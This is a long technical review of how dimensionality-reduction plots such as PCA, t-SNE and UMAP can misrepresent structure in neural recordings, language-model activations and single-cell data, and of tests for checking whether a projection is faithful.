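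Defenders of the dynamical reading have evidence that the rotations are not automatic. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* reports clear rotations during reaching but weak or absent ones during grasping. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS*, which used recordings from two people with paralysis, required the rotation to be consistent across movement directions, a stricter criterion than the presence of a loop. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, review a series of increasingly elaborate shuffling tests, the latest of which supported the view that the dynamical structure was more than a by-product of simpler features.

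The ordered sequence of activity is real, but what the rotations do is still unsettled, because several mechanisms could produce them. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in somatosensory cortex too, while monkeys corrected for a push on the arm. A system that responds to feedback could produce these rotations, and so could one that runs by itself. Kuzmina and colleagues, who include one of the original critics, argue that rotations and travelling waves are usually the same phenomenon. They also found that projection had reversed the direction of some trajectories and given others sharp turns that the full data lacked.

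### Months, years and the statistics of text

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Smooth change from January to December would by itself produce an open arch with those two months at opposite ends, so something else must bring the ends together.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the circle to how often words occur near each other. They began with word embeddings, simple models that give each word one vector and learn only from these co-occurrences. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is roughly

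Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word. M is positive when the words appear together more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings represent the leading eigenvectors of M, so the geometry of the words follows from this table.

In Wikipedia, M for two months depends mainly on the number of months between them, counted the short way round the year. Write it as C(i − j) and apply the table to a wave with a period of 12 months. The sine terms cancel because C is the same in both directions, which leaves:

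Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = cos(2πi/12) × Σₘ C(m) cos(2πm/12)

The wave is an eigenvector, and a sine wave of the same frequency is another with the same eigenvalue. The two components therefore have equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Components with different frequencies give other Lissajous curves. The same is true in networks trained on modular addition, where *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports circles only for pairs of components that share a frequency.

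Years don't wrap around, so their curve stays open. Co-occurrence of years falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, and Karkada and colleagues derived the resulting waves. With σ for the range over which co-occurrence fades and kₙ for the frequency of wave n, the variance of that wave is:

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)

For fast waves, the variance falls as one over the square of the frequency, as it does for a random walk. Both cases start from a table whose entries depend on separation, and PCA acts on both tables in the same way. The predicted curves matched those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of large language models.

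To test how robust the circle is, Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The pattern is therefore spread over the whole vocabulary, and removing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly disturbs it. The researchers could recover the order of the months from a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen".

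*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from circles and lines to any symmetry in the co-occurrences. It also derives a sphere that researchers had found in language models' representations of stars and other celestial objects.

The months lie near a circle in the model's activations, and PCA finds the plane that contains it, so these shapes are not artifacts of PCA. But they need no special explanation, because under the theory a model would learn a circle of months from text whether or not it ever had to count months.

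The same goes for linear probes, which researchers have used to predict the date of an event or the latitude of a city from a language model's activations. Karkada and colleagues proved that a weighted sum of a few slow waves approximates such a coordinate fairly well, and that adding faster waves makes it more precise. A latitude probe should therefore succeed wherever nearby places appear together in text, so its success doesn't by itself show that the model contains a map for looking things up, and the same is true of dates and a timeline.

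Co-occurrence doesn't explain everything about how a large model represents the months. "May", for example, is also a verb. In a prompt that made the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, so the network uses context to refine it.

### Does the model count around the circle?

A model could use the circle to find the month six months after August by starting at August and going halfway round. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

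They first located the calculation by copying parts of activations from one prompt into another. Before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month at the last token changed the answer accordingly in over 95% of cases. After that MLP, the success rate dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer itself began to work. So the month and the offset combine in layer 18. But they found no reliable circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the calculation, although the circle was present at the month's own token throughout.

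Instead, the model adds ordinary numbers. When asked which month is six months after August, the eighth month, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The reverse transfer, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made it output 14, or sometimes 114. If answers with extra hundreds are counted as matches, this transfer gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and it never produced a month. It worked even for questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the model had often computed the correct sum of 30 but failed to convert it to a month.

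This addition uses circles of a different kind. For every period T from 1 to 150, the team trained probes to read sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T) from the activation, where n is the sum. The probes were reliable only for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With a period of 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle. Adding a coordinate that grows with the number stretches the circle into a helix, the shape that Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had described in 2025 for numbers.

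Smoothness can't account for the short periods. On a circle with period 2, the numbers 7 and 8 are as far apart as possible. In a random walk of 100 steps, the wave with a period of 10 is the twentieth component. It has 0.15% of the variance, and nothing distinguishes it from the neighbouring waves with periods of 9.5 and 10.5. The preference for periods of 2, 5 and 10 fits the decimal system. It may well come from the statistics of written numbers, but the model also uses it. When Feucht and colleagues used the probes they had trained on addition to rewrite the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours, the answers shifted towards the new sum. They had to make the change ten times as strong as the original signal, so other parts of the activation probably carry the sum as well.

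Llama has both a month circle and number circles, but the experiments show it adding only with the number circles, even though plots of the two look equally convincing. The result for months does not apply to every smooth curve. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on a curve that represents position along a line of text, which the model uses to decide when to start a new line.

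### How one team defended its helix

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learned a vector for each number. Projected onto the first three principal components, these vectors formed a helix, with the numbers in order along it. The team knew of Shinn's work and asked whether the helix was a phantom.

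One of their arguments was that the network still works with only the leading components of its activations. They set the rest to zero, ran the remaining layers, and recovered most of the accuracy with a fairly small number of components. This shows that the components are not mere noise, but it does little to rule out smoothness as their source. If the binding energy changes gradually with the number of protons, a few slow waves would also be enough to predict most of it.

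Their other argument was that the plots for proton numbers had richer structure than phantom oscillations, including a split between even and odd numbers. Smooth data should give only one frequency per component, from slow to fast. The split is good evidence because it separates neighbouring numbers, which smoothness would keep together. It also has a physical counterpart, since the standard formula for binding energy includes a term for whether protons and neutrons come in pairs.

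Kitouni and colleagues then fitted a mathematical helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, and observed how the predictions changed as they varied its dimensions. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened their downward arcs. Choosing that part of the plot by eye favours the helix as a description, but the effects on the output don't depend on how good the plot looks.

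Going by the signature alone, a reader would wrongly dismiss the leading component of this plot as a phantom, because it simply puts the proton numbers in order, as smoothness predicts. When the team moved a point along this component and let the network finish its calculation, the predicted binding energy rose steadily, as the real energy does when a nucleus gains particles.

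## Clusters, gaps and sizes in t-SNE and UMAP plots

t-SNE and UMAP became popular largely because they often draw separate islands for groups that PCA merges. The islands often correspond to real groups, but the gaps between them, their sizes and the positions of stray points are much less informative than they look.

### How t-SNE places points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. The algorithm first turns the distances between data points into affinities, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant points. The affinity of point i for point j is:

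p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum covers every point except i, so each point's affinities add up to 1. Each point has its own width σᵢ, which determines how quickly affinity falls with distance. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours a point should have, and the algorithm adjusts every σᵢ to match. Perplexity is defined as 2 to the power of the entropy of the point's affinities in bits, so a point that divides its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The algorithm then gives each pair of points a single value, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.

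Points on the map also have affinities, which depend on their map positions y:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

The sum covers all pairs. This curve falls much more slowly than the one for the data. At a distance of 3, for example, 1/(1 + 3²) is 0.1, while exp(−3²) is about 0.0001. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the slower curve because a plane has too little room for the neighbours that a point can have in high dimensions. Its heavy tail allows moderately distant points to move far apart on the map while their affinity still matches the one in the data.

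Finally, the algorithm moves the map points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

In effect, the two points in each pair attract each other in proportion to p and repel each other in proportion to q. Early in the run, the algorithm multiplies every p by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and a later standard version used 12 for 250 steps. The extra attraction makes each cluster compact, so clusters can move past each other before the map settles.

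UMAP, which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced in 2018, works in a similar way but starts from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. The weight of a link is exp(−(dᵢⱼ − rᵢ)/σᵢ), where dᵢⱼ is the distance and rᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP doesn't make the weights add up to 1 over all pairs. Its cross-entropy objective also explicitly penalises placing unlinked points close together.

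### What the objective leaves free

Each pair counts towards the KL divergence in proportion to p. Separating two close neighbours therefore increases the divergence a lot, while the exact distance between two points that were never neighbours hardly affects it. So the objective controls which points are near each other much more than it controls the rest of the picture, though a flat map can't satisfy it fully.

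A small case shows what happens to gaps. Suppose 30 data points sit at one location and 30 at another, one unit away. t-SNE can match the affinities of this dataset perfectly by drawing two dots at a distance of

√(exp(1/2σ²) − 1)

where σ depends on the perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, the dots are 13.7 map units apart. At 40 they are 2.9 units apart, and at 50 only 1.6, although the data have not changed. Moving the two locations a thousand times further apart would change none of these numbers, because σ would grow by the same factor.

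The same adjustment hides differences in spread. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another of the same shape, and the two are too far apart to share any affinity, the points in the wide cluster get a σ ten times as large. The affinities within the two clusters are therefore identical, and the objective does not favor drawing either one larger. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes this problem in an atlas of 86,024 cells from the worm *C. elegans*, where nonlinear maps make some cell types look sparser or denser than they are. The paper compares UMAP with DensMAP, a variant designed to preserve density.

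### Strong and weak clusters can look the same

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that even the most basic reading of a t-SNE plot, that clear islands mean clear clusters, can be badly wrong. Its main results follow from a short calculation.

Suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, and 2σ² is 3. The weights are exp(−1/3) and exp(−4/3), which give affinities of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 100 to both squared distances changes the weights to exp(−101/3) and exp(−104/3), so both shrink by the same factor, exp(−100/3). That factor cancels when the algorithm divides by the sum, so the affinities are still 0.73 and 0.27. The perplexity is also unchanged, so σ stays the same. But the distances have gone from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, and their ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.015.

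Such data can exist if there are enough dimensions. Moving each point √50 along its own new axis makes any two points differ by √50 on two of the new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues measured the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, the score subtracts the average distance within the point's own cluster from the average distance to the nearest other cluster, then divides by the larger of the two. A score of 1 means perfectly compact clusters, and a score near 0 means almost no separation. If the average distance is 1 within the cluster and 2 to the nearest other cluster, the score is 0.5 before the addition and 0.015 after it. By adding a suitable constant and rescaling, they could lower the score of any clustered dataset to any positive value without changing its possible t-SNE maps. They also gave an example in which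 a map with a score of 1 is the best possible map for some dataset at every score between 0 and 1.

They demonstrated this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. They built an "impostor" dataset with almost no separation between clusters, and its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original's. Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation, but simulations with this step still produced similar plots from clusters of very different strengths. UMAP plots of the real cells and the impostor also showed similar clusters, though arranged differently. UMAP's formula similarly ignores a constant added to all of a point's distances to its neighbours. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 2, adding 100 to each leaves a difference of 1, and UMAP uses only that difference.

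The impostor contains the same groups as the original data, because adding a constant keeps every point's neighbours in the same order, but the groups are much less distinct. The plot therefore groups the points correctly but exaggerates how distinct the groups are.

Conversely, nearly identical datasets can give very different plots. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof adds a large constant to the squared distances in both datasets, then rescales them until all the points in each dataset are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and obtained strikingly different plots. They designed the changes to produce this effect, so the result doesn't show that ordinary noise would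 do the same. But points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant, so the map depends on small differences in distance.

### Proofs that t-SNE finds real clusters

t-SNE's insensitivity to an added constant is also a strength. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE is largely unaffected by the noise.

Earlier proofs support this more favourable view. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that, with suitable settings, the points of a well-defined cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball during the early exaggeration phase. Two clusters could still contract into the same ball, so Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, tracked the centres of the clusters and proved that they stay apart. Their theorem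 requires distances within a cluster to be nearly equal and distances between clusters to be somewhat larger.

t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are much less than a radius apart. For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with a radius of about d^½, the centres need to be about d^¼ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions, that is a separation of 8 for clusters of radius 64. Random linear projection to the plane needs a separation of around 64 to keep the clusters apart. In an example with ten Gaussians whose centres were half a radius apart, PCA merged them into one cloud, while t-SNE showed ten islands.

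Under these theorems, data with well-separated clusters will produce islands in the plot. The theorems don't rule out islands from other data, so they are compatible with the impostor result. Arora and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can separate most of a compact cluster from a wider one with the same centre. They count this as a partial success, but a reader who took separate islands to mean separate locations would be wrong here.

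Real clusters can also fail to appear. Bergam and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhirong Yang and others, who found well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE did not separate even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the conditions of the theorem.

### One added point can hide clusters, and outliers can disappear

Bergam and colleagues used t-SNE to plot 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the plot showed two islands. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the t-SNE plot no longer showed two islands, while the PCA plot barely changed.

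The effect comes from high-dimensional geometry. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each to the overall average is only a little over 2,000. A point added at the average is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes up much of their affinity, especially at low perplexity. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, although several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably. Including the average activation in the data to mark it on a t-SNE plot could therefore rearrange the map.

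t-SNE can also make the opposite mistake and draw real outliers too close to the other points. Each point's affinities add up to 1 however isolated it is, so even an extreme outlier is substantially attracted to some of the others. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, the gap on the map between one point and the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, or 3.3 map units if that diameter is less than 1. In practice, the ratio rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraud cases apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others. UMAP also hid distant outliers, often by placing them inside clusters.

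### The starting position

The objective has many local minima, so the final map also depends on where the points start. Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard version of t-SNE from random starting positions on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The line became tangled as the points contracted, and later steps could not untangle it. A stronger early exaggeration phase recovered the line.

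Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman showed in 2021 that default starting positions accounted for much of UMAP's apparent advantage over t-SNE in preserving the large-scale arrangement of the data. Many researchers prefer UMAP because of this apparent advantage. UMAP started from an informative layout computed from the neighbour graph, while common versions of t-SNE started from random positions. With the same kind of start, the two performed similarly. Kobak and Linderman recommended starting both from an informative layout, such as one produced by PCA.

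### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about these plots more than anyone else. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells and routinely use t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023) argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that using these plots to explore data does more harm than good.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 when the two sets have nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to keeping fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours. The map also changed the order of cell types by distance from one another, with correlations of 0.4 or less between the full data and the map. In one dataset, they found millions of small groups in which the cells were all equally close together or all equally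 far apart, and UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way.

Such distortions can lead to wrong conclusions. Chari and Pachter compared two methods for merging datasets from different laboratories. The methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the full data, but on the UMAP plots one seemed to mix them well and the other hardly at all.

Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while keeping some information about distances. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

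Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Lause and colleagues also predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% for two-dimensional PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15% and 40% of the original neighbours, while the other two kept under 5%.

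The two sets of measurements are compatible because a cell's neighbours on the map usually come from the same cell type, even though most of them are not its closest neighbours in the data. A plot can therefore be a good guide to a cell's type even if it is a poor guide to which cells most resemble it.

Chari and Pachter also raise the harder objection that standard software often uses the same neighbour graph to define clusters and to draw the map, so a map that agrees with the clusters is not independent evidence for them. Linderman and Steinerberger had raised a similar concern, because early exaggeration behaves much like spectral clustering, a method that finds groups from a neighbour graph. Lause and colleagues acknowledged that their cell-type labels came from clustering, and repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.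 This result supports using the plots to find groups, but agreement between a map and clusters from the same neighbour graph is still not independent evidence for those clusters.

Both sides accept that the maps distort distances and advise against using them for later calculations. Lause and colleagues still recommend them for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full data.

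### A disputed map of human genomes

In February 2024, the All of Us Research Program, a US government project that collects health and genetic data, published a UMAP plot of its participants' genomes in *Nature*. The plot's colours showed participants' self-reported race and ethnicity, and many of the colours appeared to form separate groups. Geneticists objected that the gaps between these groups made human populations look far more distinct than they are, because much genetic variation is continuous and many people have mixed ancestry.

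Simulations of two overlapping groups support the objection. A data point can move steadily from the centre of one group to the centre of the other while its position on the map jumps from one cluster to the other. A person with ancestry between two groups may therefore appear inside one of them, and the empty space on the plot is not evidence that such people are rare.

### Why misuse persists

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive graphics to study data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Drawing on earlier comparisons, Jeon and colleagues judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points or between clusters, comparing densities, or judging how clearly known classes separate. Researchers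 often used them for the unsuitable tasks anyway, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. One paper called t-SNE stable because its optimisation is non-convex, although non-convexity allows different starting points to produce different maps.

Evidence is mixed on whether t-SNE and UMAP show outliers well. Jeon and colleagues relied partly on a user study in which people identified outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA, but in the fraud example t-SNE hid points that PCA kept apart. The maps may help people notice points that don't fit neatly into a cluster, but they don't reliably show which points are far from everything else.

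Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to make a plot attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated clusters, and four said they did so without understanding them. Three used UMAP partly because they feared that reviewers would criticise any other method. Others had followed advice from colleagues, published papers or ChatGPT.

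Choosing settings by how well the clusters separate makes the gaps even less informative. In the example with two groups of 30 points, if someone tried several perplexities and kept the plot with the widest gap, the width of that gap would reflect how they chose the plot.

Jeon and colleagues interviewed eight specialists. Five blamed the polished software available for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes other methods less convenient by comparison. Two suggested that people prefer pictures with clear clusters. Published warnings have had little effect, so Jeon and colleagues reluctantly propose software that would choose a method and its settings to suit the task. They recognise that users might then understand even less about what the plot means.

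### Activation atlases

Interpretability researchers use the same maps, sometimes for the tasks that Jeon and colleagues consider unsuitable. For example, they often colour a t-SNE plot of a classifier's last layer by class, and readers take the plot to show how cleanly the network separates the classes.

Shan Carter and colleagues made more ambitious use of UMAP in 2019, when they introduced activation atlases. They ran a million photographs through an image classifier and kept one layer's activation at one random position in each. They placed the activations on a plane with UMAP, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated an image that would produce a similar activation. The result looks like a map of everything the layer can recognise, with fur, faces, plants and buildings in different regions.

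The area a subject covers in such an atlas depends on how often the subject occurs in the sample and how UMAP spreads its points, so a large region is not necessarily important to the network. If UMAP puts unrelated activations in the same cell, their average may be a vector the network never computes, though it will still produce a picture.

Carter and colleagues tested some of their observations on the network itself. In an atlas for the class "great white shark", they noticed a patch that looked like the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier changed its answer to great white shark. This is good evidence for that association, but it doesn't confirm the atlas's layout, since the experiment would have worked wherever UMAP had placed the patch.

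### Maps of SAE directions

Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to map the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders of different sizes. They saw groups of related entries and inferred that a larger dictionary often splits one entry from a smaller dictionary into several more specific ones. For example, one entry for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, became three in a larger dictionary. The researchers then studied the text that activated each of the three and found that one responded mainly to digits, another to letters, and the third to base64 that encoded readable text. These findings support the split without relying on how close the entries were on the map.

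The overall arrangement of such a map is much less certain. Cosines between random directions in that layer's 512 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.044. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, so about 95% of random pairs have squared distances between 1.82 and 2.18. If most dictionary entries are as unrelated as random directions, they are almost equidistant, and the relative positions of whole clusters depend on small differences. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 has a squared distance of only 0.6, well below the range for random pairs. Tight groups on the map are therefore more reliable than the distances between groups.

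In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues avoided much of this problem when they studied far larger dictionaries for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used UMAP to display the surroundings of selected entries but measured closeness by the cosine between the original vectors, so the evidence that entries are neighbours doesn't depend on the drawing. Near an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found entries for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake.

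### Maps of language-model activations

Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. t-SNE separated the topics well. Adding 220 vectors built to lie between the groups halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a similar drop, because t-SNE placed them among the existing points.

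In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plotted the vectors that attention and MLP steps add to the residual stream in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa. On UMAP plots of 500,000 vectors, attention and MLP outputs occupied distinct regions. They inferred that the two are clearly separate in the models' activation space.

As precautions, they left out the first token of each text, whose activation is unusually large, compared vectors by angle instead of length, and repeated the UMAP runs. The separation appeared in every run. In three of six LLaMa plots, a few stray points landed far from the rest, in one case squeezing nearly all the other points into a small area. The other three plots had no such points, so a stray point's distance from the rest on any one plot is not reliable evidence about the model.

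The repeated runs show that the separation isn't an accident of one random start, but UMAP could exaggerate a small difference in the same way every time. PCA is a better check, because it can't create a gap that isn't in the vectors it projects. Ning and colleagues' PCA plots also separated attention from MLP outputs, but they show averages over 128 texts for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMa. If the texts vary independently, averaging shrinks the variation between texts by factors of about 11 and 8, so the averages could separate cleanly even if many individual vectors overlapped. The PCA plots are therefore good evidence that the average attention output differs from the average MLP output. A researcher could find out how often individual outputs can be told apart by training a linear classifier on the full vectors and measuring its accuracy on new texts.

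## Tests of whether a projection is faithful

Researchers can use a classifier to check the separation of attention and MLP outputs because they know which step produced each vector. Often, though, the plot is the only evidence for a pattern, and researchers need tests that compare it with the full activations. Such tests exist for neighbours, distances, clusters, single points and loops, but a bad projection can easily score well on some of the most popular ones.

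### False and missing neighbours

A map can put points side by side that are far apart in the data (false neighbours), and it can separate points that are close in the data (missing neighbours). Venna and Kaski, in *Local multidimensional scaling*, measure false neighbours with a score called trustworthiness and missing neighbours with one called continuity. For N points and neighbourhoods of size k:

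Trustworthiness = 1 − (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k)

The inner sum covers the false neighbours of point i, the points j that are among its k nearest on the map but not in the data. The rank r(i,j) is j's place when the other points are sorted by distance from i in the data. Z is Nk(2N − 3k − 1)/2, the total penalty if every point's k neighbours on the map were the k points farthest from it in the data. Continuity uses the same formula but sums over missing neighbours and uses their ranks on the map.

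Suppose six points, numbered 1 to 6, are evenly spaced round a ring. A map cuts the ring between 6 and 1 and lays the points out in a line. With k = 2, Z is 30. Point 1's nearest neighbours are 2 and 6 on the ring but 2 and 3 on the line, so 3 is a false neighbour. On the ring, 3 ties with 5 for third and fourth place, which gives it an average rank of 3.5 and a penalty of 1.5. Point 6 gets the same penalty for point 4, and the other points keep both neighbours. Trustworthiness is therefore 1 − 3/30 = 0.9. Points 1 and 6 are also no longer neighbours on the line. Each ranks fifth in distance from the other and adds a penalty of 3, so continuity is 1 − 6/30 = 0.8.

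If the ring has 100 points, the same cut scores 0.9998 for trustworthiness and 0.990 for continuity, because it damages only two neighbourhoods. But a reader would see a line with two ends, even though the data form a closed loop.

A map can also score high on trustworthiness when every neighbourhood contains errors. Suppose a map of 10,000 points, with k = 10, shows ten false neighbours for every point, and that these neighbours have an average distance rank of 100 in the original data. Its trustworthiness would still be 0.991. Low scores can mislead too, because a map with random positions scores about 0.5 when k is much smaller than N.

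### Distances and gaps

Stress measures how well a map preserves distances:

Stress = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ Dᵢⱼ²

D is the distance between two points in the data, and d is their distance on the map. *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (Smelser, Miller and Kobourov, 2024) showed that normalized stress depends on the size of the map. For example, if four points are all one unit apart in the data, mapping them to a square with sides of one unit gives a stress of 0.06. Doubling the size of the square raises the stress to 1.78, which is worse than the score of 1 for putting all four points on the same spot.

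Smelser and colleagues compared three maps of a standard dataset of iris flowers. One came from multidimensional scaling, which tries to match distances, one came from t-SNE, and one had random positions. By resizing the maps, they could produce all six possible rankings by stress, including some that put the random map first. They therefore rescale each map to the size that gives it the lowest stress before scoring it. The square then scores 0.03 at any size. Another solution is to calculate the rank correlation between distances in the data and in the map, which resizing can't change.

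Readers also identify clusters by the empty space between points, which these scores don't measure directly. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE added patterns that the data didn't contain. The two maps still had nearly the same stress and trustworthiness scores.

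Their alternative, the Gap Index, divides the map into triangles with data points at the corners. It compares each triangle's share of the total area with the share of the triangle that the same three points form in the original space, then divides the difference by the larger share. A triangle with 10% of the area on the map and 2% in the data scores 0.8, a sign that the map has stretched the gap.

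### Bad maps with good scores

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, tried to make bad maps that score well. They trained a network to copy a t-SNE map and then to move the points while keeping an estimate of a chosen score high. On sensor recordings of human activities, the points collapsed towards a corner and the classes were poorly separated. Yet trustworthiness fell by only 0.02 when it was the chosen score, and continuity by 0.01 when it was. Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a map, but a high score is not enough to accept one.

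Misleading maps were less likely to score well on Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of neighbours that the data and the map have in common by the number that appear in either set, so a neighbour placed just outside the neighbourhood counts as much as one placed far away. In an example from a talk by Telea (2025), altering a map lowered trustworthiness from 0.99 to 0.98 and continuity from 0.99 to 0.97, but lowered Jaccard similarity from 0.37 to 0.13.

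### Clusters in the original space

Bergam and colleagues proved that nobody can reliably infer the strength of clusters from a t-SNE map, so researchers should calculate measures such as the silhouette score from the full activations.

A classifier is weaker evidence of distinct clusters when the groups come from the plot. Suppose someone cuts a single round cloud of points in half and labels the halves A and B. A classifier could separate A from B almost perfectly, even on new points, because the cut defined the labels. A better test is to plot a histogram of the points along the line between the centres of the two groups. Two distinct clusters give two peaks with a dip between them, while the halved cloud gives one peak at the cut. The histogram should use points that were not used to choose the line, because when there are fewer points than dimensions, some direction will separate almost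 any two groups.

### Repeated runs

t-SNE and UMAP use random numbers, so an obvious check is to run them again. To compare two maps, researchers use Procrustes alignment. They shift, rotate, reflect and resize one map to bring its points as close as possible to the same points on the other, then measure the remaining differences.

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (August 2026), Nylund, Correll and Padilla compared repeated runs of UMAP with default settings on 31 datasets. They made 1,000 maps of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, and 10 or 100 maps of each larger one. Some datasets gave much more stable maps than others. For one made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could reach different conclusions.

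Stable maps can still be wrong. When Nylund and colleagues used UMAP to map a sample from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the median of 1,000 aligned maps was almost identical to a single map. Both showed dense and sparse patches that the distribution doesn't have, because every run started from the same sample and UMAP reproduced its chance irregularities. For a similar reason, *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* argues that scores should compare a map with the underlying signal instead of the noisy data, though researchers usually know the signal only in simulations.

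Nylund and colleagues therefore suggest changing the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the overfitting with little effect on the usual quality scores. Larger changes made the maps worse at preserving neighbours but generally improved several measures of larger-scale structure. The researchers also warn, citing earlier work, that quality scores are easy to manipulate. They recommend showing readers how much the maps vary, for example with an ellipse around each point marking where it lands in different runs.

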